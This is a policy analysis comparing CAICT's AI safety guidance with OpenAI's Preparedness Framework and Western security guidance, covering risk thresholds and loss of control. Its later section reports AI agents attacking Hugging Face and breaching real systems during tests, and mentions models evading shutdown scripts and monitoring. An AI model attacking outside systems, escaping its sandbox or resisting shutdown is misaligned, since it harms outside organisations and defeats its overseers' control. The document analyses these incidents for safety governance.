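CAICT offers developers the Preparedness Framework as an example of how to decide which frontier risks to accept. It names version 2 and links to the correct file, but most of its description doesn't match that version:

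| | CAICT's description | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Four | Two, High and Critical |
| Release | Only at medium risk or lower | Allowed at High with sufficient safeguards |

Everything in CAICT's column matches the first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in which OpenAI rated a model's risk before and after safeguards. CAICT may have relied on older notes or a summary. It correctly mentions the safety advisory group.

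OpenAI explains the changes at the end of version 2. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its work. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It split autonomy into self-improvement, which it now tracks, and two research categories. It removed persuasion after deciding that it didn't meet the criteria for severe harm, and now handles it through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying.

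Like CAICT, Help Net Security missed the last change to the framework. Its *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still lists "harmful persuasion", though the rest of the list is up to date.

The change also drew criticism from the commentator thezvi, whose *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* faulted OpenAI for downgrading and excluding key risks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate governance framework to show how it meets that code and a Californian law. CAICT's list is therefore out of date for OpenAI's main framework, but tracking persuasion would still be consistent with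 Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code.

The error about release matters more. A Chinese developer that followed CAICT's summary would think OpenAI refuses to release any model above medium risk. Copying that rule would make it stricter than OpenAI, which wouldn't be a serious problem. But it wouldn't learn how OpenAI justifies releasing a High model, which is the more useful part of version 2 for a company whose models are improving. To justify a release, OpenAI lists the plausible routes to severe harm, matches each with a safeguard, and decides how to measure whether that safeguard works.

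CAICT's summary also leaves out the risk that self-improving AI will speed up AI research beyond people's ability to supervise it. CAICT praises self-improving agents in its industry survey, so a reader of both reports could easily conclude that self-improvement has only benefits.

### The approaches side by side

The differences are easier to see in a table. The last column mostly describes OpenAI, whose framework gives the clearest rules.

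| | CAICT | Western security guidance | Frontier-safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Harm to users, companies and society from AI in use | Attackers or errors that misuse an agent's access | Severe harm through misuse or loss of human control |
| What it examines | The product and its use, with separate tests of models | The agent and everything it connects to | The model, including before its release |
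| Main evidence | Company practices, news reports, CAICT's benchmark and other people's experiments | Known attacks and realistic scenarios | Tests of dangerous abilities and analysis of how harm could occur |
| Capability thresholds | None of its own | None | High and Critical |
| When to stop | If a serious risk can't be reduced soon, postpone or cancel | Keep agents away from sensitive tasks | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified them |
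| Outside testing | CAICT's own tests, which are voluntary and mostly anonymous | Attack tests, with few shared standards | METR, government institutes and others, often at the developer's discretion |
| Content rules | Central | Minor | Mostly handled elsewhere |

China's content rules explain some of the difference. Chinese companies must complete an official safety assessment and filing for many public generative AI services, and must label what their models produce. CAICT builds part of its benchmark around these duties, and the first of its three guardrails is a keyword filter. OpenAI also restricts content, but its severe-harm framework covers very little of the content it restricts.

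Readers can easily confuse the two approaches because "red lines" (红线) can refer to limits on either content or behaviour. In CAICT's benchmark, "bottom lines and red lines" is a category of content tests. But CAICT also reports that scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao signed a statement in Shanghai in July 2025 calling for red lines on AI's behaviour. A model can stay within the content limits and still cross a behavioural red line. For example, when the invoice assistant pays a criminal, it outputs an account number and an amount, which no content filter would flag.

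Content benchmarks have an advantage over capability thresholds because they address harms that are already common. A chatbot can be far below all of OpenAI's thresholds and still give dangerous advice to a lonely teenager.

### Does CAICT neglect severe risk?

A critic could make a good case that CAICT's emphasis does differ from that of Western frontier-safety work. CAICT writes at the start of its 2025 Governance Report that attention worldwide has moved from large-scale risks to the safety problems that hold back industry. This is true of some governments, but CAICT's own survey of recent policy includes contrary evidence, namely California's law on the transparency of frontier models, a New York law that it says sets safety red lines for the most advanced models, and the Shanghai statement.

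CAICT's account of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, also became weaker. The 2024 Risk Report correctly says that the companies promised to set risk thresholds and to pause development and deployment if the risk became too great. The 2025 Governance Report counts 20 signatories but says only that they promised to complete certain tests before release. It omits the thresholds and the pause, which are the hardest promises to keep.

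A critic could add that CAICT knows what it is leaving out. It suggests disguised tests to find hidden abilities in dangerous fields such as chemistry and biology, which is close to Western practice, but it doesn't specify which test results should lead a developer to delay a release. Elsewhere it cites the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons as a risk whose probability is hard to calculate. That is true, but OpenAI's thresholds allow a developer to act without calculating it, because they depend on what a model can do.

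The more sympathetic reading is that CAICT writes mostly for companies that deploy models. A hospital can't halt a model's development, but it can close a port or limit permissions, so it would find CAICT's report fairly helpful and the Preparedness Framework nearly useless. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners don't set capability thresholds either, but that doesn't mean their governments ignore severe risk.

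This second reading explains most of the difference, and it means that critics often compare the wrong documents. It is fairer to compare CAICT's advice to users with Western security guidance. By that standard, the advice does well on ordinary software security and badly on prompt injection and groups of agents. A Chinese developer's own safety policy would be the fair comparison for the Preparedness Framework.

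But CAICT writes for developers as well as users. Development is one of the three stages in its 2025 framework, and CAICT tells developers to define the frontier risks they will accept. The only example it gives them is an outdated account of OpenAI's rules. The lack of thresholds is a gap for developers. CAICT could have filled it, without adding material for users such as hospitals, by asking each developer to name a few dangerous abilities, say how it tests for them, and state in advance what it will do if a model has them.

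People at CAICT do take part in international work on severe risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists Liu Bo and Hu Naying of CAICT among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute, Alibaba, Ant Group and Huawei. Pan Xudong, who worked on the Fudan study of self-copying models, also contributed. All of them took part as individuals, so their participation doesn't show that CAICT or any other employer agrees with every priority.

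The Singapore document combines the two Western approaches. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. Some, such as least privilege, traceable identity and human oversight, are also in the advice from CAICT and AIIA. Others go beyond CAICT's 2025 report, especially "multi-agent stability", which concerns how groups of agents behave together. For each principle, the companion report describes relevant rules in China, the United States, Singapore and the EU, along with technical practices from industry. It also acknowledges that the evidence for some principles is much weaker than for others, and that work on groups of agents is still at the research stage.

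The main report covers loss of control in much more depth than CAICT does. Bengio and colleagues write that models which undermine control are now a major practical challenge for safety testing. They call for tests that still work when a model recognises them, and for ways to check AI supervision, because developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI. If the supervising model makes the same mistakes as the model it supervises, its approval is weak evidence, and a busy engineer may not notice the problem.

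Open models, which anyone can download, also make it hard for China and the West to divide severe risks between them. By common benchmarks, these models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model could appear in an open model, Chinese or otherwise, within a year. CAICT already worries about open models and tests them for harmful code, so checking for the most dangerous abilities before release would be a natural next step.

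### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the attack happened while the system was trying to complete a task. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. These incidents are better evidence than the shutdown and blackmail experiments in one respect, because the agents broke into systems belonging to real organisations.

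In the cybersecurity section of its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the sandbox and monitoring meant to contain it, and that the company would then struggle to track every other risk as well. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Its agents still attacked another company, because a written policy doesn't by itself secure a test environment.

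Western security guidance came less close to describing the attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warned that agents may find loopholes and bypass instructions to reach their goals, but they were writing for organisations that run agents in their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published a month before the attack, covers agents deployed for harmless purposes and explicitly excludes criminals' use of agents to attack others. An agent that attacks an outside company on its own during a test doesn't fit well into either category, though the forum does warn that an agent may cause harm while trying to carry out a harmless request.

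CAICT identifies loss of control as a risk and cites models that got around a shutdown script. It also recommends several measures that would help contain such agents, including minimum permissions and strict control of network connections. But it places these measures in the deployment stage, after the developer has tested the model. In its framework, CAICT treats testing as a way to discover danger and doesn't consider that a capable agent might harm outsiders during the test.

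Much of OpenAI's response was the kind of ordinary security that CAICT favours. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then introduced sandboxes, isolated networks and continuous security tests. A properly isolated agent can't attack Hugging Face, whatever its goals.

OpenAI's new monitoring is less ordinary. Filters look for suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool calls and reasoning. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. That may be fast enough for a long attack, but in the example of the false flight cancellation, 120 agents gave up their passengers' seats within ten minutes. The agent's permissions therefore still have to limit what it can do before the alert. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging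 Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. CAICT recommends monitoring too, but companies could plan more easily if its recommendation included figures like this one.

In the same weeks, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was then developing, had reached Critical, the company's highest threshold, in cybersecurity. Astra was a different model from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Help Net Security reports that the finding was preliminary. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before its release.

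The threshold therefore led OpenAI to slow down because of what a model might be able to do, before anyone had used that model to cause harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's tighter safeguards to the possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face attack. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, who said that work would remain stopped until OpenAI met the new requirements. Nothing in CAICT's reports would clearly have required a Chinese developer to do the same, since CAICT lets each company decide which risks are acceptable.

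The episode also shows how fragile such promises are. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026 it announced that Astra might already have reached that level, but it did not say that it was rewriting the framework until 18 August. The company was therefore revising its rules when it had strong commercial reasons to continue and might already have needed the new version.

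In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's precautions into research, internal deployment and external deployment. CAICT's three stages are development, deployment and use, so they include no separate stage for the months when a developer's own staff and agents use a model before any customer does. CAICT also has no obvious channel for reporting an incident in which an agent breaks into another company. Its database collects flaws in AI systems, but the hacking ability behind such a break-in isn't a software flaw in the usual sense. CAICT notes that the Frontier Model Forum's members have worked on a procedure for telling each other about dangerous abilities as well as flaws.

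CAICT could fix the first problem with a small change to its framework. It could tell developers to apply its deployment rules on networks, permissions and monitoring before they first test a new agent.
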